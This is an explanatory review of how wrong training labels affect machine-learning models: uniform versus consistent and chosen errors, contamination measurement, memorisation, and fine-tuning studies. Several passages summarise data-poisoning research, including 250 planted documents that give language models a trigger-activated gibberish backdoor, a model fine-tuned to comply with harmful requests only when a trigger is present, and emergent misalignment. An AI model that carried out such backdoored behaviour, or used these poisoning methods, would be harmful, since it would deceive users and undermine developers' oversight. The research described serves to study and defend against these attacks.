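# Wrong labels in training data: whether they worsen a model's failures, and how much contamination it takes

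## What counts as a wrong label, and how contamination is measured

Machine-learning models learn from examples, and in most kinds of training each example comes with an answer, called a label. If a photograph of a deer is labelled "deer", training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model outputs "deer" for that photograph. Training doesn't check whether the label is true, so if the same photograph is labelled "horse", it adjusts the weights just as strongly towards "horse".

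Annotators mislabel some training data, software that guesses labels from captions makes more mistakes, researchers corrupt labels on purpose to study the effect, and attackers may do the same to sabotage a model. It is hard to tell from the literature how much harm these wrong labels do, because the main results seem to conflict. An image classifier can still get most test pictures right when a quarter of its training labels are scrambled, while 250 bad documents among billions of words can plant a hidden behaviour in a language model. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the kind of error, how researchers counted it and which failure they were looking for.

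### Labels in three kinds of training

In image classification, the label is one class from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 small training pictures, has ten classes, and ImageNet-1k has a thousand. The label is wrong when the picture shows something else. In object detection, the label should include a box around each object, so it can also be wrong because a box is missing. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that missing boxes were by far the most common error and that wrong class names were a minor one.

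Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specific dataset. For a language model, that dataset usually consists of prompts with written responses, and the whole response is the label. *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination* (2025) fine-tuned 23 small models on data of which 25% to 100% was corrupt. Whether a label is wrong is less clear-cut here than with pictures, since a response can be false in one sentence and correct in the next.

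In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the label is the answer key. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, such as a mathematics question, instead of copying a given response, and an automatic checker compares each final answer with the key. A match earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If the key is wrong, the checker rewards a mistake and gives nothing for the correct solution. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguish a wrong key from a faulty checker, which can reject a correct answer because of its format even when the key is right.

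### Uniform, consistent and chosen errors

Uniform noise replaces labels at random, so the errors have no pattern for a model to learn. For example, someone might pick 100 photographs at random from a set of 1,000 and give each a new label drawn at random from all ten class names. A deer might then be labeled a ship or a frog.

A clerk who cannot tell deer from horses and labels deer as "horse" makes consistent errors, meaning that similar pictures are mislabeled in the same way. Researchers imitate these errors by replacing the labels of certain classes with fixed wrong ones. For CIFAR-10, they usually relabel trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses and cats as dogs, as *Drainage* (2025) does.

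Someone who wants to do damage would choose carefully which photographs to mislabel. To create errors of this kind, Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, trained a separate small network, ranked the photographs by the size of their gradients (how strongly each one would change the network's weights), and changed the labels of the highest-ranked photographs.

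The three overlap. "Consistent" describes which wrong answer an example gets and "chosen" describes which examples get one, so an attacker who puts the same false answer on selected examples produces labels that are both consistent and chosen.

### Why "40% noise" is ambiguous

The contamination rate is the share of training examples whose label is actually wrong. Papers often give a different figure, the share of labels that the researchers redrew, and the two differ whenever the hat contains the right answer. Take CIFAR-10 and redraw 40% of the labels, which is 20,000 pictures. Each new label has a one-in-ten chance of landing on the true class, so about 2,000 pictures keep a correct label by luck. That leaves 18,000 wrong, or 36%. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, give the general formula. With N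 classes and a redrawn share ρ, the expected contamination rate is

ρ × (N − 1) / N.

For a hundred classes the correction is trivial (39.6%). For two classes it halves the figure, to 20%.

The other convention excludes the true class when drawing replacement labels, so a 40% noise setting makes 40% of the labels wrong. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) calls the convention that includes the true class "symm-inc" and the one that excludes it "symm-exc". Both conventions remain in use. *Efficient Adaptive Label Refinement for Label Noise Learning* (2025) draws from all classes, so its 80% setting on CIFAR-10 makes 72% of the labels wrong. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) excludes the true class.

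Some papers leave it unclear whether a randomly drawn label can be the true one. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (de Farias and de Castro, 2025) defines noise as a draw from all K classes with probability φ and calls the result approximately 100·φ% noise. By that definition the figure is too high, because some draws return the true label. But the paper also explains a symmetric curve in its two-class experiment by saying that the labels invert as the noise rises. Drawing from both classes could never invert them, so the code may have excluded the true class.

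At moderate rates the two conventions differ by only a few points, but at 100% they produce different experiments. Labels drawn from all ten classes have no connection with the pictures, so there is nothing to learn. When Baygorrea and Gomes gave every picture in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a label that was certain to be wrong, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. To score that badly, a network must have learned a good deal about how to tell the digits apart.

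With fixed swaps, the stated rate can overstate how much of the dataset is wrong. *Efficient Adaptive Label Refinement* applies its rate class by class, and its CIFAR-10 swaps affect only five of the ten classes (it swaps cats and dogs in both directions), so "40%" means about 20% of the whole dataset. A rate of "100% wrong" also needs checking. Zhu and Kang had to discard 16.4% of a supposedly all-wrong mathematics set, mostly because the answers were right.

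### Share and number

A hundred wrong answers make up 10% of a fine-tuning set of 1,000 examples and 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. Only experiments can show whether these two cases are equally bad, and the answer varies by type of failure, so a description of contamination needs to include both the share and the number.

The clearest case for measuring contamination by the number of bad examples, rather than their share of the data, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) from scratch, and mixed 250 malicious documents into the training text. Those documents held about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which was 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.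 Models of every size learned the planted behaviour, which was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest model looks about twenty times more fragile than the smallest when contamination is measured by share, but about equally fragile when it is measured by number.

Accidental errors and attacks also scale differently with dataset size. If annotators err at a steady rate, doubling the dataset doubles the number of wrong labels, so a percentage of the dataset describes their errors well. An attacker can add only a limited number of documents, and that number does not grow when someone else collects more clean data.

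Both figures depend on the stage of training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage for a language model, there are no separate labels because the model learns to predict the next token of the text itself. That enormous body of text comes largely from the public web, which outsiders can edit. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of it. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would mean roughly 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, whereas 250 were enough. Fine-tuning sets are far smaller, so a few dozen bad examples can be a noticeable percentage. Bad examples also get in by different routes, such as an outside contractor who writes the responses. In RLVR, a single wrong answer key is used many times. Zhu and Kang's set-up took 16 attempts at each problem and went through the data three times, so each wrong key was used to grade 48 attempts.

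### The failures at issue

The most familiar failure is lower accuracy on test examples. Horváth and colleagues trained an image classifier that reached 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the original labels. It reached 77.7% when 25% of the labels were changed at random to another class, and 74.9% when the same share of errors was chosen rather than random.

A classifier can also become fragile, meaning that it labels a picture correctly but mislabels it after a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice. An ordinary test set contains only unaltered pictures, so test accuracy can stay high even as the classifier becomes more fragile.

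A language model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow subject may start giving harmful or malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It has no real counterpart in image classification, and a test confined to the fine-tuned subject would miss it.

Planted behaviour is even harder to spot because it appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular word or pattern. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. They then tested it with the trigger, without it, and with a similar-looking phrase that should have no effect. The attack succeeds if the model complies in the first case and behaves normally in the other two, so a routine evaluation would not detect it.

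Experimenters and attackers both corrupt data deliberately, but their situations differ. An experimenter keeps the clean copy, knows which labels are wrong and can train the same model on both versions to measure the difference. An attacker wants a particular outcome, usually has access to only part of the data and needs to stay hidden. Corruption by an attacker is called data poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, gives it its own class. According to the OECD's summary, the catalogue sorts attackers' goals by whether they violate a system's availability, its integrity or someone's privacy. Souly and colleagues are experimenters acting as attackers, so their results show what an attacker could do given access to the data, but not how easily a real attacker would get that access. They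 note that this second question is less well studied for fine-tuning data.

### How often labels are wrong by accident

Experiments that corrupt 20% or 40% of labels should be compared with the error rate that ordinary carelessness produces. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) gave the standard early estimate of that rate in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an average of at least 3.3% across ten datasets. They used software to flag labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, then showed each flagged example to five paid workers (for the two largest datasets, only a sample of the flagged examples). A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers accepted it. The estimate is a lower bound because nobody checked the examples that the software did not flag.

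| Dataset | What it holds | Wrong labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (test) | handwritten digits | 0.15% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 (test) | small pictures, 10 classes | 0.54% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| IMDB (test) | film reviews | 2.90% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 (test) | small pictures, 100 classes | 5.85% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| ImageNet (validation) | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% | Northcutt and colleagues |
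| QuickDraw (all) | quick sketches | 10.12% | Northcutt and colleagues |

Newer audits in which people checked every image have found higher rates of wrong labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators reviewed all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found about 12% wrongly labeled, double the 2021 figure. That 12% includes 4,150 images (8.3%) for which a different ImageNet class fits and 1,886 (3.8%) that show no ImageNet class at all. A third of the images show objects from several classes, so a single label can be right but incomplete. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) starts from the same re-annotation and reports a rate of 8.09% on a retained subset of 30,908 records. These figures are all valid, but they measure slightly different things.

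All of that concerns test images, and Volkov and colleagues make no claim about ImageNet's training set. The best evidence on training data is an audit of RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had seven students inspect every page over about two years. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong overall and 10.45% in the training portion. The rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. About half of the documents with wrong labels fit none of the 16 categories.

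The errors in RVL-CDIP are consistent. Of the documents labeled "letter" that received a corrected label, 83.9% were memos. Software of the kind Northcutt and colleagues used does poorly on such errors, because a model trained on these labels learns the same errors and becomes confident in them. The best reported model agrees with 98.8% of the labels, so if a tenth of the labels are wrong, it must be reproducing most of the wrong ones.

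Benchmarks made up of difficult examples have more wrong labels, because a mislabelled picture looks like a hard one. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 32% of the ImageNet-derived images in ImageNet-Hard have no correct label. Automatic labelling also produces many errors. *Logistic-Normal Likelihoods for Heteroscedastic Label Noise* (2023) cites an estimate that 38% of the labels are wrong in Clothing1M, a set of a million pictures that software labelled from their captions. Answer keys for specialist tasks can be even worse. Zhu and Kang found that 62% of the answers were wrong in a sample from a database-query dataset.

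The share of wrong labels depends a good deal on how many people label each example and how their labels are combined. For CIFAR-10N, three paid annotators relabelled each CIFAR-10 training picture. *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (2024) reports that 17.23% of labels are wrong with a single annotator and 9.03% with a majority vote. A "worst" version, which uses a wrong label wherever any of the three gave one, is 40.21% wrong. Experiments on "40% human noise" often use this version, which has a much higher error rate than any one annotator produced.

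Ordinary human mistakes fall somewhere between uniform noise and consistent error. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which introduced CIFAR-10N and the hundred-class CIFAR-100N, describes them as a mixture of the two, more complicated than the synthetic versions. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into families of five, such as kinds of tree. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that 35% of the wrong labels in CIFAR-100N stay inside the right family, compared with about 4% expected under uniform noise. It also examined CIFAR-10H, another relabelling, using the label from one random annotator per picture. There, 62% of the wrong labels but only 10% of the right ones were on pictures where fewer than nine in ten annotators chose the true class.

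## How a network can learn the right answer from partly wrong labels

Suppose a ten-class dataset contains 1,000 similar photographs of deer, and 600 of them have a wrong label drawn at random from the other nine classes. The other 400 are labeled "deer". The 600 wrong labels are spread over nine classes, so each one, such as "ship" or "frog", appears on only about 67 photographs. A model that had to give all 1,000 photographs the same answer would match the most labels by answering "deer", even though most of the labels are wrong.

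The same count gives a general limit. With K classes and a share p of labels moved at random to one of the other K − 1 classes, the true class keeps a share of 1 − p and each wrong class gets p / (K − 1) on average. The true class stays the most common label as long as

1 − p > p / (K − 1), which is the same as p < (K − 1) / K.

That puts the limit at 50% wrong labels for two classes, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Experimenters who redraw labels from all the classes can reach the limit but not pass it. Baygorrea and Gomes passed it on MNIST by leaving the true class out of the draw. The limit holds only for uniform noise. If all 600 wrong labels were "horse", they would outnumber the correct labels 600 to 400.

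In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested how close to the limit a real network could get. For every correctly labelled MNIST digit they added up to 100 examples with random labels, and the trained network still got more than 90% of the test digits right. A random label is right one time in ten, so each set of 101 examples has about 11 correct labels and about 10 of each wrong label. About 89% of the labels are then wrong, but the correct label is still slightly more common than any other.

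### Shared patterns first, individual wrong labels later

The vote count assumes that the model has to treat the 1,000 photographs alike, but a large network can use details of a single picture, such as an odd patch of background, to output whatever label that picture has. This is called memorisation, which means fitting a training example's label without learning a rule that carries over to new examples.

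In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that a network can memorise random labels. They replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one, and a network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 training pictures. Its accuracy on the test pictures was about 10%, the same as guessing. Fitting the random labels took only a small multiple of the usual training time. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted about 95% of random labels. When the researchers corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network still fitted every training label, and test accuracy fell steadily as the contamination rate rose.

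So these networks have more than enough capacity to learn the wrong labels. They can still learn the right answer because they learn shared patterns before individual exceptions.

The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly makes small changes to the weights that lower the error on a few examples at a time. Before training, a ten-class network gives each class a probability of roughly 10%. With cross-entropy, the usual error measure, each example pushes the output for its own label up by 1 minus the current probability, and pushes every other output down by its current probability. Of the 1,000 deer photographs, 400 are labelled "deer" and about 67 carry each wrong label, so the total push is 400 − 1,000 × 0.1 = +300 on "deer" and about 67 − 100 = −33 on each wrong class. Training therefore links features the photographs share, such as antlers or thin legs,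 to the "deer" output, because the wrong labels are split among nine classes.

That shared push disappears once the network gives "deer" a probability of 40% and every other class 6.7%, because its output then matches the mix of labels. But a single photograph labelled "ship" still pushes "ship" up with a strength of 0.93. The network can fit that label only by using features peculiar to that photograph, so memorisation takes over at this point. This calculation is idealised. Real deer photographs share some features and not others, so in practice the two phases overlap.

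The arithmetic also gives a testable prediction. The cross-entropy error, or loss, on one example is −ln of the probability that the network gives to its label. For a wrongly labelled deer, the loss should first rise from 2.3 (a probability of 10%) to 2.7 (6.7%) and fall only later. George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022) observed this kind of rise in *Lazy vs hasty*. They gave 15% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures a random wrong label, trained a ResNet18 (a common image network), and tracked the loss on correct and wrong labels separately. At first the network learned only the correct labels, while the loss on the wrong ones rose. In the run they describe, the network began to memorise the wrong labels when the loss on the correct ones had dropped to 1.25. That corresponds to a typical probability of only 29% on the right class, so memorisation started well before the network had finished learning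 the correct labels.

George and colleagues also trained a copy of the network with its internal features kept almost fixed, so that it behaved much like a linear model. The copy began to memorise earlier, at a loss of 1.5. From then on it learned correct and wrong labels together, and its best test loss was worse. This suggests that the network learns correct labels first partly because it can build new features as it trains, as well as because of the vote count.

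Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues had described the same order of learning in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. Accuracy on clean held-out pictures peaked early, then declined as the networks fit the wrong labels. In another test they trained 100 networks for a single pass through the data and recorded how often the networks got each of 1,000 examples wrong. With real data, there were some examples that nearly every network got right and others that nearly every network got wrong. Random data had no shared patterns to make some examples easier, so all were about equally hard. They also found that regularisation, meaning anything in training that favours simpler models independently of how well they fit the data, could hold back memorisation with little harm to the learning of real patterns.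 Dropout, which switches off random units of the network during training, did this well.

The length of training therefore matters a lot. A network stopped near the peak has learned most of the shared patterns and memorized few of the wrong labels. If training continues until the network fits every label, test accuracy can fall even at contamination rates far below the limit. This is probably why Horváth and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier lost 16 points of accuracy when 25% of the labels were wrong at random, although the true class would have remained the most common label up to 90%.

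### What wrong labels cost in data

Staying below the limit helps only if there are enough examples for the correct labels to reliably outnumber the wrong ones. In a two-class problem where each label has a 45% chance of being wrong, the expected split among 100 examples is 55 correct to 45 wrong. But the number of correct labels typically varies by about 5 either way, and in nearly one dataset in five the wrong labels equal or outnumber the correct ones. With 10,000 examples, the expected split is 5,500 to 4,500, and the number of correct labels typically varies by only about 50.

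When a fraction p of the labels are wrong, the correct label's average lead per example is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. Random variation in that average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The number of examples must therefore grow in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2p)² to keep the lead larger than the variation.

Angluin and Laird proved a result of this form in *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988). They considered a learner that chooses, from N candidate rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. For two classes, with each label flipped at random with a probability of at most p (below one half), they showed that

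m ≥ 2 ln(2N / δ) / (ε² (1 − 2p)²)

examples are enough to find a rule with an error of at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Compared with clean labels, p = 10% multiplies the number by 1 / 0.8², or about 1.6. At 40% the multiple is 25, and at 45% it is 100. So a tenth of the labels being wrong is cheap to make up for, while going from 40% to 45% makes the bill four times as large.

These numbers are worst-case guarantees, and many problems need fewer examples. The proof also assumes that the learner can find the best candidate rule, which SGD isn't guaranteed to do.

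A model can still learn the right rule when some examples are more likely to be mislabeled than others. In *Linear Distance Metric Learning with Noisy Labels*, Alishahi, Little and Phillips (2023) studied a linear model that learns whether two points are "close" or "far". Random noise shifts the distance before a cut-off turns it into a label, so pairs near the cut-off are mislabeled most often. Because the noise is symmetric, no pair is mislabeled more than half the time, however strong the noise. They proved that, with enough examples, the model recovers the true rule to any desired precision.

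Rolnick and colleagues found that networks trained on MNIST needed about 2,000 correctly labelled digits to reach 90% accuracy when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Including the random labels, the total rose from about 22,000 to about 510,000, a factor of about 23. The correct label's lead shrank from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51. If the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of that lead, it should rise by a factor of about 21. That is close to the measured increase, though two points are a weak test of the rule.

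### Tolerance measured in astronomy

Some of the clearest measurements of how wrong labels affect two-class accuracy come from astronomers, who sort huge numbers of candidate objects and know that some of their training labels are wrong. In *Classifying Exoplanet Candidates with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chaushev, Raynard and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognise the dips in a star's brightness that a passing planet causes. They tested the effect of wrong labels by swapping a growing share of the labels on 24,000 simulated brightness records, for which they knew every true label. Accuracy was about 94% with clean labels. It declined in a straight line, losing only about 4 points by the time 45% of labels were swapped, and then fell steeply near the two-class limit of 50%. Beyond 50%, the network learned the labels the wrong way round and its accuracy approached zero.

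Angluin and Laird's multiple implies that 24,000 labels with 45% wrong could be worth as little as 240 clean ones. A loss of only 4 points suggests that this task doesn't need many examples. The simulated records without a planet contained only noise, which makes them easier to reject than real false alarms. A network trained on 100,000 simulated records classified only 80.1% of real ones correctly. Chaushev and colleagues also limited memorisation by using dropout and by stopping training if the error on held-out records rose too far.

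Random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote, have tolerated far fewer wrong labels. Wright, Smartt and colleagues (2015), in *Machine learning for transient discovery in Pan-STARRS1 difference imaging*, used one to separate real new objects in the sky, such as supernovae, from flaws in image processing. Its performance hardly changed until they had flipped about 6% of the training labels, and then it got worse. They report that an earlier random forest, built for another sky survey, tolerated around 10%.

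The gap between 6% and 45% is probably due as much to the score as to the method. Chaushev and colleagues measured the share of all answers that were correct. Wright and colleagues set their forest's cut-off so that only 1% of the flaws would pass as real objects, then measured the share of real objects it rejected, which was 10.6% with the original labels. That score depends on the few flaws that look most like real objects, so a few wrong labels among them could change it a lot. The trees in Wright and colleagues' best forest could also keep splitting until a single training example was left, which makes it easy for a tree to memorise a wrong label. Chaushev and colleagues cite a less sensitive variant, the probabilistic random forest, which lost less than 5% with more than 45% of the labels wrong.

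Wright and colleagues also flipped labels in the test set and left the training set alone. Even low rates of flipped labels made the measured performance much worse. Random errors in training labels can largely cancel out, but a wrong test label makes a correct answer count as a mistake. The forest seemed to miss 172 images of real objects, some of them showing the same object, but Wright and colleagues judged about 77 of those images too doubtful to count as real. Removing doubtful cases like these would lower the missed share from 10.6% to about 6.2%.

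### Fine-tuned language models

The evidence is mixed on whether networks cope better with wrong labels during fine-tuning, when they have already learned many shared patterns. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested three fairly old models: GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Qwen2 with 0.5 billion and Llama-2 with 7 billion. In one task the models learned from 10,000 customer reviews to label a review as positive or negative, with 20%, 30% or 40% of the training labels flipped. The table gives their accuracy on 1,000 reviews with clean labels.

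| Model | Clean labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

All three models lose less than 4 points with 20% of labels wrong, and two of them have severe losses at 40%. But in the study's appendix, flipping 40% of GPT-2's labels at random gave 82.3%, while flipping labels chosen for their estimated influence on the model gave 75.5%, the same figure as in the main results. So at least one entry in the table appears to describe chosen errors rather than uniform noise, and the others may too.

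Results at 40% also vary widely with the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of the newly added weights. The study repeated the Llama-2 experiment with three other seeds, and accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. About 6,000 of the 10,000 reviews had correct labels, yet one run scored far below chance. A correct majority makes the right answer learnable, but it doesn't ensure that a given training run will produce it. Most figures in the table come from a single run, so Llama-2's apparent gain at 30% is probably due to chance.

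The study also covered translation and question answering. The wrong labels in these tasks were unrelated sentences or answers from elsewhere in the data, so no single wrong answer could become common. The translation results fit the vote count well. With 40% wrong labels, Llama-2 fell from 52.0 to 50.4 on BLEU, a 100-point score for overlap with a reference translation, and Qwen2 fell from 44.8 to 42.7. The question-answering results don't fit it, because the drops were much larger. Qwen2's score fell from 68.0 to 49.7, and Llama-2's fell from 85.7 to 52.2 with 30% wrong labels but only to 73.9 with 40%. Unstable training could explain why Llama-2 scored higher with more wrong labels, but Qwen2's steady decline seems to be a real effect of the wrong labels.

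Errors in the input did far less damage than errors in the labels. Adding typing or grammar mistakes to the same shares of the reviews left sentiment accuracy within about half a percentage point of the clean result. Training fewer weights didn't reduce the damage from wrong labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tested this on GPT-2 with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. With 40% wrong labels, LoRA reached 73.9% accuracy, against 75.5% for full fine-tuning. The paper cites earlier work that found such methods more robust, and LoRA does leave less room for memorisation.

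### More labels or cleaner ones

A fixed budget can often buy either a few careful labels or many cheap ones. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) measured this trade-off for an encoder, a language model that reads a text and picks one of several listed options instead of writing a reply. It might decide, for example, which department should handle a customer's message. A larger language model produced 2,818 training messages with labels and 1,065 test messages. Khan and Misri replaced some of the training labels with another option at random. For comparison, they trained a much simpler classifier on the same labels, using only the words and letter sequences in each message.

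| Wrong labels | Encoder | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| none | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| 10% | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 40% | 78.1% | 66.4% |

The encoder's results with wrong labels come from one training run at each rate. At 10% wrong labels, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4. The two models perform about equally well with clean labels, but the simple classifier loses more than twice as much as the encoder when 40% of the labels are wrong. The encoder probably loses less because it needs fewer examples, so it can better tolerate some of them being mislabeled. With only 143 clean messages, it reached 74.3%, against 52.6% for the simple classifier.

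The encoder's stated confidence changed at a lower share of wrong labels than its accuracy did. Trained on clean labels, it was overconfident by 6.6 points on average. With 10% wrong labels, it was underconfident by 4.6 points, though its accuracy had hardly changed, and with 40% it was underconfident by 24.3 points. The deer arithmetic predicts this underconfidence, because a network that matches labels that are 40% wrong should give its best answer a probability of only about 60%. Part of the effect may come from a later step that adjusts the model's confidence, since that step also used corrupted labels.

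Khan and Misri then worked out how many clean messages would have given the same accuracy. The full set with 20% wrong labels performed like about 1,098 clean messages, or 39% of its size. Half the set, with the same error rate, performed like a clean set 34% of its size. Angluin and Laird's formula requires 2.8 times as many examples when 20% of labels are wrong, so the noisy set should match a clean set 36% of its size. The match is closer than we should expect, since the formula is for two classes and most of these questions had between three and twelve options. At 40% wrong labels the formula predicts only 4%, but the encoder did about as well as it would have with 450 clean messages, or 16%. More options should help, because random errors then spread over more wrong answers. Khan and Misri themselves regard only the order of magnitude of their conversion from noisy to clean messages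 as reliable.

Wrong labels also did more harm than missing ones, each cancelling the benefit of about two correct labels. The full set with 20% wrong labels still contained 2,270 correct ones, and training on only 2,108 clean messages gave 87.0% accuracy, so deleting the 548 wrong labels would have recovered essentially all the lost accuracy.

To reach 82% accuracy, the encoder needed about 859 clean messages, or about 2,149 with a fifth of the labels wrong. So labels with that many random errors save money only if they cost less than about 40% of the price of clean ones. The encoder reached 84% with 1,226 clean messages, but didn't reach it with the noisy set even using all 2,818.

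Cleaning the labels helps much less at lower error rates. A second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels, and Khan and Misri estimate that random errors at that rate would lower the encoder's score by about 0.1 points, though errors between easily confused options would lower it more. Their messages are all artificial, and the test messages came from the same source as the training ones, so these figures may not hold for real customers or human labellers.

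## Why consistent and chosen errors do more harm than random ones

Suppose all 600 wrong labels among the 1,000 deer photographs are "horse", outnumbering the 400 correct ones. By the same arithmetic as before, the first push of training is +500 on "horse" and only +300 on "deer". The features the photographs share now lead to the wrong answer, and the network will probably call a new deer a horse.

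When all the errors agree, the true class stays ahead only while 1 − p > p. The limit is therefore 50% wrong labels, whether there are two classes or a thousand. Human mistakes usually agree only in part. If a fraction q of the wrong labels goes to the most common wrong answer, the true class leads as long as

p < 1 / (1 + q).

This gives a limit of 50% if all the wrong labels agree (q = 1), 67% if half of them agree (q = 1/2), and 90% if they are spread evenly over nine wrong classes (q = 1/9), which is the figure from the previous section.

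Collecting more photographs from the same source and stopping training early both help against random errors, but they don't help here. More photographs only make the 600-to-400 majority for "horse" more reliable, and stopping early fails because the error is a shared pattern, which the network learns in the early phase.

The 50% figure also applies to each kind of example separately, so the contamination rate of the whole dataset can be misleading. Labeling every deer in CIFAR-10 "horse" corrupts only 10% of the dataset, but leaves a network no correct labels to learn what a deer is.

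### Contradictory solutions in a language model's training text

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared random and consistent errors by training small language models from scratch on a mix of correct and wrong step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. A random error changed one step to a plausible wrong result, such as 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. A consistent error applied one false rule to every problem of a type, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

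One set of runs tested the 50% threshold almost directly. When half of the solutions contained consistent errors, the smallest model (3.5 million parameters) rated the wrong solution as more likely in 53% of comparisons. It did so in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions were wrong, as in the deer example, and in 90% when 80% were wrong.

The main experiments asked a harder question, which is whether a model favours the correct answer when correct and wrong solutions are equally common. Each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. A model that merely reproduced these frequencies would give half of its probability to the correct solution and half to wrong ones. If the errors were random, it couldn't predict which wrong solution the text contained, so it would have to spread the second half over all the candidates, about 12 per problem on average. Krestnikov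 therefore added up the probability of every wrong solution that the error generator could have written:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)).

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many wrong solutions are possible. The usual measure, pair accuracy, compares the correct solution with a single wrong one. With 12 candidates, a frequency-matching model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%, so it ranks the correct solution higher in every comparison even though it doesn't favour the truth.

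| Parameters | Random errors: share | Random errors: pair accuracy | Consistent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

Against random errors, the largest of these models gave the correct solution 9 points more often than frequency matching would. Measured by pair accuracy, its excess over chance was 37 points, about four times as much. Low shares in the smaller models are not evidence that they favoured errors, because small models spread probability over strings they never saw. Even on a related set of problems with no wrong solutions, the 3.5-million-parameter model reached only 64.1% out of a possible 100%. On a second body of text, in which each problem appeared only once, the preference for correct solutions was already visible at 12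 million parameters (57.6%) and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

Models trained on consistent errors did not favor the correct solution at any size. They rated it as more likely slightly less than half the time because the wrong solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. Krestnikov found much the same on Wikipedia paragraphs in which each name was always replaced with the same other name, such as "France" with "Japan". The models rated the true paragraph as more likely in 46% to 49% of comparisons.

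Pair accuracy is a poor measure of preference because it rises when the wrong votes are split among different answers. But that splitting is useful in practice, since a model usually outputs its most probable answer. When Krestnikov let the 86-million-parameter models write their own solutions, the one trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and the one trained with consistent errors solved 35.5%. Much of that gap could come from split votes, as in the original deer example.

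The revised paper withdraws three claims from its first version: that the preference exists at every model size, that consistent errors do better than the truth, and that a more complicated false system loses more probability. The last, its central claim, rested on an experiment with several competing false rules. Going from one false rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, which looked like strong evidence. But the share only went from 47.9% to 47.8%, so splitting had produced the whole jump.

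A cleaner test of complexity used a single false rule that added to a product an offset from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. A longer table makes the rule more complicated, but in the 86-million-parameter model the correct solution's share was 55.6% with one entry and 51.3% with 64. The one-entry version is an exception to the main finding. Its error is fully consistent because it adds the same number every time, but the correct solution's share stayed above 50% at every model size. The rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution right. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference, so it would be too strong to say that training never favours the truth over a consistent error.

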